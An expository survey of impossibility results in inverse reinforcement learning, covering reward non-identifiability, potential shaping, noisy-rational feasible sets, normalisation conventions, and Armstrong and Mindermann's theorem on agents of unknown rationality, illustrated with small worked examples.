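# Impossibility results in inverse reinforcement learning and ways around them

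## Inferring a reward from behaviour: the problem and its terms

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward over time. In IRL, the reward function has to be inferred from known behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) first stated the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Typical cases listed in Kang (2026), *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, include an economist watching workers choose between job offers, a health researcher studying how physicians pick treatments, and an engineer recording expert helicopter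 pilots. In each case the data include situations, actions and what happened next, but no rewards.

The method can work on a very large scale. The biggest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*) is in Google Maps. Researchers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

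Several theorems rule out a general solution to inferring a reward from behaviour. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and an observer who does not know how rational the agent is can fit any reward function to it. In some environments the behaviour determines the answer, but no practical computation can find it. The proposed ways around these results change the set-up. The observer may see the agent in more environments, receive corrections, watch an agent that knows it is being observed, or take turns with the agent in choosing actions. How much the theorems matter depends on the purpose. Anyone who wants to know what a person really prefers needs the right reward function. An engineer who only wants a machine to imitate someone can accept a wrong one as long as it helps the imitation, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse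 Reinforcement Learning*.

### Environment, value and regret

The demonstrator is the agent whose reward function is to be inferred, usually a human. Papers also use the terms expert, teacher and advisor. The learner is the system that tries to infer this reward function and act on it. The environment is everything that responds to actions, excluding the reward. Formally, it is a Markov decision process without a reward function, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

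Suppose a woman has two rooms, a kitchen and a study. The state is the room she is in. Her actions are to stay and to move, and both always succeed. The environment consists only of these states and actions and their results, so it doesn't include what she likes. Her reward function gives 1 for each step she begins in the study and 0 for each step she begins in the kitchen. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Two examples are "go to the study and stay there" and "never move".

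To compare policies one needs a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its size, a reward two steps away for 0.81, and so on. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards. If she starts in the study and remains there, the value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. From the kitchen the same stream of rewards starts one step later and is worth 9. Regret is the value lost by following some policy instead of the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write it as a difference:

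Regret(π, R) = V(best policy for R) − V(π),

where π is the policy, R is the reward function, and both values use R. For the policy "never move", starting in the kitchen, the regret is 9 − 0 = 9. R here is the demonstrator's true reward function. A learner that does not know it cannot compute its own regret, which is why guarantees about regret have to come from proofs.

### Why a reward function and not a copy

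A learner could copy the expert's policy without inferring a reward function, and for a fixed task that is often enough. The case for inferring the reward function is that it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as Abbeel and Ng (2004) put it in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their example is highway driving, where blindly repeating an expert's trajectory would fail because the traffic is different each time. Writing the reward function by hand is also hard, because a driver trades off speed, following distance, lane changes and much else. Although Abbeel and Ng can both drive, they doubted that they could put weights on these things.

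The clearest reason to infer a reward instead of copying behaviour is that the environment may change. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied little, so there is no data on how Danes buy cars when the tax is low, and no behaviour to copy. Rawat and Rust describe how economists estimated car owners' preferences from behaviour under the high tax and then computed what the same people would do under other rates. The two-room example shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a caretaker starts to turn everyone out of the study after a single step. A copy of the woman's old policy would walk back to the study every time. Whether she would want that depends on how much she minds the walk, which can't be determined from the old policy. Going back each time is best if walking doesn't reduce her reward, but if each walk reduces it by 2 units,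 she does better to sit in the kitchen.

The other reason to infer a reward is to outperform the demonstrator. A learner that knows what the demonstrator was trying to do can do it better, instead of copying the demonstrator's mistakes.

### Optimal and noisily rational demonstrators

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the reward produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this link the planner, a map that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and so contains all of an agent's rationality and biases. Most of the literature uses one of two simple planners.

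An exactly optimal demonstrator takes only actions of the highest value. A noisily rational demonstrator, also called Boltzmann-rational, makes mistakes, but makes expensive ones less often than cheap ones. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a in state s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally ever after, and β, which is zero or more, measures rationality. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the demonstrator approaches exact optimality. The formula has roots outside computer science: *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) cites work in economics from 1959 and in psychology from 2009. For the woman in the two rooms, with no cost of walking, it gives these numbers:

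| Room | Action | Q | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | stay | 8.1 | 29% | 1% |
| Kitchen | move | 9.0 | 71% | 99% |
| Study | stay | 10.0 | 71% | 99% |
| Study | move | 9.1 | 29% | 1% |

At β = 1, her policy is worth about 6.4 out of a possible 9 when she starts from the kitchen, a regret of about 2.6. A learner that copied her policy would have the same regret, but one that knew her reward function would have none.

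The noise helps the learner. An exactly optimal demonstrator shows which action is best but not by how much. Here the learner can recover the margin from the ratio of 71 to 29, whose natural logarithm is 0.9, the difference between the two Q values. This works only if the learner already knows β, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged.

Kang derives the exponential rule from two different explanations of the noise. In the economists' version, people maximise exactly, but at each moment a shock that only they can see makes each action a little more or less attractive. In the version common in machine learning, the agent gets a bonus for being unpredictable. Both versions count future shocks or bonuses in the value of an action, which changes the numbers slightly but not the form of the rule. Kang proves that, with suitable scaling, the two versions produce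 identical behaviour, so no amount of data could distinguish them.

### Three ways to fail

Even a complete record of a perfectly rational demonstrator may leave many reward functions standing. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell with having seen this in 1998. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal and every demonstration fits. The usual name for the collection of all reward functions that are consistent with the behaviour, given an assumed planner, is the feasible set, and Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the estimation of that whole set as the proper task. Some of the variety in it is harmless. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes no preference between policies. For that reason a reward function counts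 as identifiable if the evidence fixes it up to changes that do not matter. Other differences do matter. Before the caretaker arrived, the woman would have gone to the study and remained there whether a walk cost her 0 or 2, so both reward functions fit everything she did. Afterwards they call for opposite behaviour. A learner that guessed 0 when the truth was 2 would keep walking back and run up a regret of 5.8. Skalse and Abate prove that this pattern is general: under the standard planners the ambiguity does no harm as long as the learner uses the reward function in the environment where it learned it, and nothing guarantees that it carries over to another. (One large family of such ambiguities, potential shaping, adds terms built from any function of the state and leaves every optimal policy unchanged.)

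The link from reward to behaviour may itself be unknown. Suppose that a walk does carry a penalty of 2 for the woman, and that she is also impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5. Being in the study is then worth only 2 to her, so the trip has a total value of −2 + 0.5 × 2 = −1, and she stays in the kitchen. A learner that takes her discount factor to be 0.9 will find her behaviour optimal only if the penalty for a walk is at least nine times the reward for a step in the study. It may just as well conclude that she does not value the study at all. Skalse and Abate show that even a slight error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. Assuming noisy rationality is a poor safeguard, because human errors are often systematic. People repeatedly forget, procrastinate and act on false beliefs, and a learner using the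 noisy model treats each repetition as further evidence that they meant it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that if nothing is assumed about the planner, any reward function is compatible with the behaviour, and observing the agent in more environments need not help. The learner needs a normative assumption about what counts as rational, or about which rewards are likely, and behaviour alone cannot supply it.

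The remaining obstacle is computation. In *IRL is hard*, Vanessa Kosoy constructs an environment in which the demonstrator's reward function depends on a single unknown bit. The record of the demonstrator's actions determines that bit, so a learner with unlimited computing power could find it. But the relevant messages are encrypted, and if public-key cryptography is secure, no learner that runs in feasible time does noticeably better than one that ignores the demonstrator. A longer record or a correct model of the demonstrator does not remove this difficulty.

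### Identifying the reward and acting well

A learner can have low regret without identifying the reward function. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) give a simple example in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the task never changes, the learner can watch one optimal demonstration and repeat it in every later round, acting optimally but learning nothing more about the reward function.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does something similar in a less trivial way. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just collided or is in the middle lane, with weights that the learner does not know. The learner searches for a policy whose expected discounted total of each feature nearly matches the expert's. Since a policy's value is the weighted sum of these totals, two policies with nearly equal totals have nearly equal value under every permitted set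 of weights, including the true one, so the learner does not need to find the true weights. However, the learner's policy only matches the expert's value approximately, so its regret is small only if the expert's was.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a demonstrator who is still finding out which actions are rewarding, and assumes only that the demonstrator's average regret per step shrinks towards zero. In the simplest setting, with a single state, a learner that always copies the demonstrator's previous action loses in total at most one unit more than the bound on the demonstrator's own loss. A learner can find the best action, but no method can reliably estimate the size of the rewards, because for every method there is some demonstrator of this kind on whom its accumulated error grows in proportion to time. If the demonstrator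 is noisily rational and its estimates converge to the truth, the rewards can be inferred from how often it takes each action, once the sum of the rewards is fixed.

Identifying the reward is a stronger result than achieving low regret in one setting. A learner that has identified the reward, and can plan, can act well in any environment it understands. Low regret in one setting does not guarantee this, but it is often what a user needs, and it can be possible when identification is not. Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a guarantee of this weaker kind. Under strong assumptions about the demonstrator, the learner attains most of the available value in the long run.

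The significance of each of these results depends on four features of its set-up. The first is what it assumes about the demonstrator, which may be exact optimality, noise of a known form, or nothing. The second is who chooses the environment. Amin and colleagues can identify the reward function when the learner picks the tasks, but lose that guarantee when nature picks them. The third is who acts. In *IRL is hard*, the learner only watches until the demonstrations are over, whereas in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* it decides at every step whether to choose the action itself or leave the choice to the demonstrator. The party whose chosen action takes effect at a given moment has control, and the fourth feature is who can observe which party that is. It matters even whether the environment can observe this, because Kosoy's impossibility result still holds when control changes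 hands and the environment can detect the change, but fails when control is hidden from the environment.

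## A perfectly rational agent: many rewards fit the same behaviour

The oldest impossibility result in inverse reinforcement learning concerns a demonstrator that never makes a mistake. Even a learner that knows the demonstrator is perfect, and also knows the environment, the discount factor and the complete policy, cannot work out the reward function. Russell (1998) observed this in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the mathematics in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the underlying question to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by observing the policies that are optimal for it.

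### Degenerate rewards

The simplest reward function that fits any behaviour is zero everywhere. Another gives a reward of 1 for the action the demonstrator takes in each state and 0 for any other action, so any observed policy receives the maximum reward at every step. Cao and colleagues let the reward for the observed action be any positive number in each state, but then the observed policy may not be optimal. Suppose the demonstrator always stays in its current room, and staying gives a reward of 1 in one room and 100 in the next. An agent in the first room would do better to move, even though the move itself gives no reward. Using the same positive reward in every state avoids this problem.

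For reward functions that depend only on the state, Ng and Russell described the full set of solutions. Let V(s) be the value of following the demonstrator's policy from state s. The policy is optimal exactly when, in every state s and for every alternative action a,

E[V(s′) | s, the demonstrator's action] ≥ E[V(s′) | s, a],

where s′ is the next state and E is the expected value. Since V is a weighted sum of the rewards, these conditions are linear inequalities, and the zero reward satisfies all of them.

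Suppose the woman has a garden as well as a kitchen and study, with each one step from the others and no penalty for walking. If she always goes to the study and stays there, the inequalities require only that the study be worth at least as much as the kitchen and at least as much as the garden. Her behaviour doesn't show which of the other two she prefers, which a learner would need to know if someone locked the study.

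Ng and Russell used optimisation to choose one solution. Their algorithm selects the reward function under which the demonstrator's action beats the next best action by the widest margin, within a limit on the size of the rewards. It also subtracts a penalty for large rewards, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* presents as a preference for simplicity. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, a light penalty produces a reward of 1 in the study and −1 in both other rooms. A heavier penalty produces 1 in the study and 0 elsewhere, and a very heavy one produces 0 everywhere, so in each case the kitchen and the garden have the same reward.

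### Potential shaping

Other reward functions fit the same behaviour without looking degenerate at all. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to generate them from any reward function R. Choose any function Φ that gives a number, the potential, to each state, and set

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The agent in effect pays the potential of the state it leaves and receives the discounted potential of the state it enters. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted extra terms add up to

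[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does every later term, so these all cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the starting state, and no policy can change that state. The values of all policies from that state therefore shift by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The argument does not use the transition probabilities, so it holds in every environment with the same discount factor.

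Take two rooms, A and B, with two actions in each. "Stay" leaves a person where they are and "go" takes them to the other room. Going from A costs 1, and nothing else earns or costs anything. With a discount factor of 0.9, a person in A does best to stay there, which is worth 0, while going is worth −1. Now add shaping terms with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10:

| Room | Action | True reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
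|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| A | go | −1 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 8 |
| B | stay | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 |
| B | go | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |

Staying in A is still optimal, even though "go" has a reward of 8. A person who leaves and stays in B loses 1 at every step from then on, a discounted total of 9. A person who goes straight back loses 10 one step later, which also comes to 9 after discounting. Either way, leaving A is worth 8 − 9 = −1, the same as before, so an observer who sees the person stay in A can't tell the two reward functions apart.

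Suppose the environment then changes so that "go" leaves the person in A. A learner that has stored the shaped reward as a table of states and actions still assigns 8 to "go" in A, so it chooses "go" forever. Under its own reward function, it earns 8 + 7.2 + 6.48 + … = 80. Under the true one, it loses 1 at every step, for a discounted total of −10, when staying would have given it 0. The stored 8 includes 9 added for arriving in B, which later losses in B used to cancel. Now the person never reaches B, so those losses never occur.

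The error arises when the learner averages over next states to get a table of rewards for each state and action, not from the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell. In their formula the reward also depends on the next state, and the shaping term for pressing "go" and remaining in A is 0, which leaves the correct reward of −1. Skalse and Abate point out that the averaged table is equivalent to the original reward function only for one particular set of transition probabilities.

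Keeping the next state in the table still does not solve the learner's problem. In the original environment, nobody can press "go" and remain in A, so any reward for that transition is consistent with everything the person did. Skalse and Abate call this freedom S′-redistribution. The rewards for individual next states can change in any way that preserves the average for each state and action, and the rewards for transitions that never happen can take any value. After the change to the door, the arbitrary reward for pressing "go" and remaining in A determines what the learner does.

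### The exact feasible set for a noisy demonstrator

A noisily rational demonstrator provides more information, but still not enough. Cao and colleagues work with an agent that gets a bonus for unpredictability, with weight λ, which plays the part of 1/β. They prove that the reward functions consistent with its policy π in a given environment are exactly those of the form

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

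where v is any function of the state and the expectation is over the next state after action a in state s. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward function, and v is then the agent's optimal value under it.

For this agent, the probability of an action is exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ), so λ log π(a|s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s). Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γE[V(s′)], and rearranging gives the formula with v = V. The proof must also show that every v is possible. Cao and colleagues build the reward function from an arbitrary v, then subtract v from the optimal value under that reward. The equation for the optimal value implies that the largest difference across states is at most γ times itself, so it cannot be positive, and that the smallest is at least γ times itself, so it cannot be negative. The difference is therefore zero in every state.

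Counting the unknowns also shows that many rewards fit the same policy. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n unknowns remain free. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, a perfect record of the policy provides 300 independent numbers for 400 unknowns.

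Skalse and Abate's results imply a similar formula for an exactly optimal demonstrator. The reward is v(s) − γE[v(s′)] minus a shortfall for each action, which is zero for optimal actions and can be any positive number for the others. For a noisy demonstrator, the shortfall is −λ log π(a|s), which the learner can calculate from how often the demonstrator chooses each action in each state. This rules out the zero reward unless the demonstrator chooses all actions with equal probability. The function v remains free in both cases because choices depend on the sum of immediate and expected future rewards, and the same sum can be divided between them in many ways.

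Economists had this result nineteen years earlier, in 2002. Kang credits it to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved that, for people with private shocks to their tastes, two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities only if they differ by a term built from a function of the state. Kang's lecture note of June 2026 restates the result for machine learning and adds that it holds however rich the data are. More observations make the estimate of π more precise but do not help determine v.

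If the demonstrator faces a deadline, observing it in a single environment can be enough to identify the reward. Suppose the demonstrator acts for a fixed number of steps, the reward function does not change over time, and the learner knows the payoff at the end. On the last step, only that known payoff lies ahead, so the learner can infer from the demonstrator's choices how the immediate rewards of the actions compare. One step earlier, the same actions also lead to states with different prospects, and the learner can infer how much better one state is than another from the change in how often the demonstrator picks each action. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and colleagues, prove that this identifies the reward up to a constant if the actions differ enough in the states they lead to. In rooms A and B, two decisions are enough, provided the learner sees many repetitions. Most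 records of behaviour have no such final step, but observing the demonstrator under several discount factors or in several environments can similarly separate immediate rewards from future ones.

### Which ambiguities are harmless

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the learner does with the reward. Skalse and Abate distinguish between finding a best policy and ranking all policies. The ranking matters when the learner cannot carry out the best policy, or can only approximate it, and has to choose among inferior ones. Their results amount to the following guarantees, for a learner with unlimited data and a correct model of the demonstrator:

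| What the learner observes | Best policy, same environment | Ranking of all policies, same environment | Best policy after a change in transitions or discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only some of the optimal actions | no | no | no |
| All the optimal actions in every state | yes | no, except in trivial cases | no |
| A noisily rational policy | yes | yes | no |

The zero reward shows why seeing only some of the optimal actions is not enough. If the woman always goes to the study, the zero reward fits her behaviour because it makes every policy equally good, but a learner that settles on it may sit in the kitchen. If the learner knows that she takes every optimal action from time to time, it can rule out the zero reward because she never sits in the kitchen.

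Even then, the person's choices don't reveal the full ranking. Someone who always orders tea from a menu of tea, coffee and water has shown which drink they like best, but not which they like second best. The frequency of each mistake provides the missing information. If the person mistakenly orders coffee more often than water, they must prefer coffee to water.

The last column of the table contains no "yes", and Skalse and Abate show that even a small change in the transition probabilities can cause problems. They measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies alike, and a small distance guarantees a small regret. After any change in the transition probabilities, however small, the feasible set contains reward functions as far apart as the scale allows. In the two-room example, the learner may have assigned a reward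 of 1,000 to pressing "go" and remaining in A, because that never happened in the original environment. If the door in the new environment sticks once in a hundred tries, the expected reward for "go" is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 9, and the learner presses it whenever it is in A. The less often the door sticks, the larger the assigned reward must be to have this effect, but the original data don't limit its size.

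The same holds for the discount factor, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. With the shaped rewards in the first table, lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.88 reduces the later losses in B from 9 to about 7.3. The reward of 8 for leaving A now outweighs those losses, so the learner leaves, even though doing so loses 1 under the true reward and gains nothing.

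These results concern guarantees, so they describe the worst reward in the feasible set. A learner biased towards small or simple rewards would probably not select the value of 1,000, and may do well in practice. But that bias is an assumption about what people want, and behaviour in the original environment gives no evidence for it.

### Choosing one reward by convention

Since the data leave one free number per state, a learner can produce a single answer by using a rule to fix those numbers. The simplest rule sets v to zero, so the reward of an action is λ times the logarithm of its probability. Cao and colleagues observe that many algorithms based on maximum entropy implicitly do something equivalent, and so treat the demonstrator as ignoring the future.

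Economists usually set the reward of one action in each state to zero and call that action the anchor. In Rust's model of a manager who decides when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement. Kang shows how to compute the other rewards. The action probabilities give the differences between Q values. Because the learner knows the anchor's reward, the anchor's probability also gives an equation with only one solution for the value of each state. The learner can then use these values to compute every other reward.

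*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) uses a third rule. It picks the reward function with the smallest average square, weighting each state-action pair by how often it occurs in the demonstrator's long-run behaviour.

To see what such rules achieve, take a noisy person in rooms A and B who stays in A 75 percent of the time and chooses evenly between the two actions in B, with λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. The formula of Cao and colleagues gives a different reward function for each rule. The last column shows how often a person with those rewards would choose "go" in A if it no longer led anywhere:

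| Rule | A, stay | A, go | B, stay | B, go | "Go" in A after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | −0.29 | −1.39 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 25% |
| "Stay" earns 0 | 0 | −4.75 | 0 | 3.65 | 0.9% |
| "Go" earns 0 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 32% |
| Smallest average square | 0.33 | −0.47 | −0.11 | −0.41 | 31% |

While the door works, all four reward functions reproduce the person's behaviour exactly, so any of them would serve for predicting or imitating it. Once "go" stops working, their predictions range from less than one percent to almost a third, and the choice between two anchors accounts for the whole range.

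Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation, not a restriction, meaning that every pattern of choices fits some reward function with the anchor at zero. That is correct for the environment in which the choices were made, but in a forecast about a different environment, the anchor's value is a factual claim. If the bus company has an invoice for a new engine, the anchor rests on evidence from outside the behaviour and reduces the ambiguity. If the modeller writes zero because the equations require some number, the forecast depends on an arbitrary choice.

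A convention gives statisticians a definite target, which they need before they can ask how fast an estimate improves. Belomestny and colleagues prove a rate of improvement for their least-squares reward. If two numbers describe the state and the Q values have two derivatives, a thousand times more data reduces the squared error by a factor of about a hundred. The estimate converges to the reward that the convention selects, which need not be the demonstrator's. In the abstract, they present the method as resolving the ambiguity, but in the introduction they describe it more carefully as selecting one member of the compatible class.

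Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, handle the ambiguity through their measure of error. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. They also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can do better when the transitions are deterministic and the model is correct. Their measure scales each error in the weights by how sharply the fit to the data worsens in that direction. A change in the weights that amounts to potential shaping does not affect the fit, so it adds no error, however large it is. The fast rate therefore applies only to the part of the reward that can be inferred from behaviour.

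Restricting the form of the reward is a different kind of remedy, because the data can contradict a restriction but can never contradict a choice of anchor. Suppose the learner assumes that rewards depend only on the room. The person's preference for staying in A then implies that A has better prospects than B, while the even split in B implies that the two rooms have equal prospects. No reward function of this form fits the person in the table, so the learner can tell that its assumption is wrong.

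Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, relies on a restriction of this kind. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from the learner's, and builds the classifier's score from two parts, one meant to represent the reward and the other potential shaping. Kang shows that with deterministic transitions, even perfect training recovers only the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which simple counting would also provide. That quantity can be split unambiguously into reward and shaping only if the reward depends on the state alone, transitions are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and training reaches the exact optimum.

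## An agent of unknown rationality: the theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann

A man eats a bar of chocolate every evening. He may love chocolate, he may care more about his health and give in each night, or he may eat from habit and hardly notice the taste. A learner can choose between these explanations only if it knows something about how well he pursues what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that if it knows nothing about this, his behaviour places no restriction on his reward function. They also argue that preferring simple explanations, the usual way to resolve this kind of ambiguity, does not help.

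### Planners and compatible pairs

The theorem assumes that the learner is given the environment and the man's whole policy, including what he would do in situations that never arise. Observing him for longer would therefore add no information. The theorem also assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that the policy is deterministic.

Let p(R) be the policy that a planner p returns for a reward function R. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if

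p(R) = π.

In the previous section, the learner knew p and looked for the reward functions that fit π. Now it has to find both p and the reward function from π alone.

Theorem 1 of Armstrong and Mindermann states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R. For example, the hypothesis that the man wants above all never to touch chocolate is consistent with everything he does if his planner makes him eat it every evening whatever his reward function is.

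In terms of probability, the learner wants to know how likely the behaviour π is under a reward function R:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p)·P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. It cannot compute this until it has assigned a probability P(p) to each planner, and π doesn't provide those probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

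Observing the man in more environments does not help either, because we can combine them into one large environment in which the starting state determines which of the original environments he is in. His policy then covers all of them, and the same one-line proof applies.

### Half of the worst possible regret

A learner that cannot find the reward function might still look for a cautious policy that does reasonably well under all of them. A theorem that Everitt and colleagues published in 2017 limits how well this can work. For every policy π,

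max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R).

In words, whatever the learner does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the largest regret possible.

To see why, take the reward function R with the widest gap between the best and worst policies, and call that gap M. No regret can exceed M. Suppose the learner's policy falls short of the best by x under R, which makes it M − x better than the worst. Switching to −R reverses the order of all policies, so the learner's policy now falls short of the best by M − x. The two regrets add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

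Suppose the learner decides on each of ten evenings whether to give the man chocolate, scoring 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. Being wrong every time scores 20 less than being right every time. Giving him chocolate on five evenings scores 10 less than being right every time, whether or not he should have it, and no other plan has a better worst case.

A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft objected that this part added little to work by Everitt and colleagues, who had studied an agent that sees a corrupted version of its reward. The reviewer advised them to emphasize their result about simplicity, which was new.

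### Why simplicity does not help

"No free lunch" theorems like these show that, without assumptions, no method of inference has an advantage. The usual remedy is to assume that simple explanations are more likely. For example, infinitely many curves pass through five points on a straight line, but people draw the line. This remedy would work here if the planner in the proof of Theorem 1 were complicated, because a learner that favors simple explanations would then reject it.

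To test this hope, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to be about as long as the list of results.

They then construct three absurd pairs that are all compatible with π. Two use the reward function Rπ from the previous section, which gives 1 for whatever the demonstrator does and 0 for anything else.

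| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the man |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π for every reward function | 0 everywhere | He wants nothing and eats by reflex |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Rπ | He wants to do exactly what he does, in every detail |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −Rπ | He hates everything he does and always chooses the worst |

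The anti-greedy pair comes from negating both the planner and the reward function in the greedy pair. For any planner p, the planner −p reverses the sign of the reward function and then plans as p would, so −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) is compatible with π, so is (−p, −R), because −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

A program can easily build each absurd pair from any compatible pair (p, R). It first applies p to R, which produces π. To get the indifferent pair, it wraps π in a planner that ignores its input and adds a reward of zero. To get the greedy pair, it turns π into Rπ and adds a planner that searches for the largest reward, which needs only a loop and a comparison. Negating both the planner and the reward of the greedy pair gives the anti-greedy pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if none of these conversions, nor the double negation of an arbitrary pair, lengthens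 the shortest program by more than c.

By Proposition 7, all three absurd pairs in such a language have complexity within c of the lowest complexity of any compatible pair. Suppose the simplest compatible pair, (p, R), has a program a million bits long. Adding the instructions that convert (p, R) into an absurd pair lengthens the program by at most c bits. If c is 500, each absurd pair has a program of at most 1,000,500 bits, and no compatible pair has one shorter than 1,000,000 bits.

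Proposition 8 concerns the true pair (p, R) and its negation (−p, −R). Adding an instruction to reverse both signs turns a program for (p, R) into a program for (−p, −R) and lengthens it by at most c. The same instruction turns a program for (−p, −R) into one for (p, R), so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c.

Suppose the man likes the taste of chocolate but cares more about his health, and pursues both sensibly except in the evening. In the negated account, he dislikes the taste and wants to be ill. He works against his own wishes all day by eating well, and does what he wants only when he eats the chocolate bar in the evening. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, and neither needs a much longer program than the other. A learner that adopts the negated account will look for the policy that is worst for him.

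### The part that is only argued

The two propositions show that absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, but not whether the sensible explanation is just as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair's complexity is well above the minimum (Conjecture 9). They do not prove it, and they point out that a formal definition of "sensible" would probably solve the whole problem.

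They argue partly that a sensible pair contains more detail than an absurd one. A sensible pair determines how much value the man loses through his mistakes in every situation, so it contains a lot of numerical information about his biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A sensible account of a person has to specify the strength of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. In the absurd pairs, the loss is trivial to state, since it is zero for the indifferent and greedy planners and 1 at every step for the anti-greedy one.

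They also argue that much of this information is not in the behaviour. People who see the same behaviour explain it differently. A 1984 study found systematic differences between American and Indian explanations of the same acts. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about lotteries. The answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions affects what people report about their own values. Choosing one sensible pair therefore means choosing one person's judgement over others'. Finally, philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour without finding one, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign, but not proof, that the problem is difficult.

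The disagreement between judges is better evidence than the amount of detail, because a full record of the man's policy is also enormously detailed, and the shortest program for it might already describe his biases. The conjecture holds only if the information that the sensible pair adds to the policy exceeds c. The reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft complained that it assumed this without justification, but accepted their explanation.

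### Objections

Complexity depends on the programming language. One can design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair needs a very long program. Switching between two given languages changes complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the conversions are short in ordinary languages. A learner also couldn't use the rigged language to find the true pair, because only someone who already knew the pair could design it.

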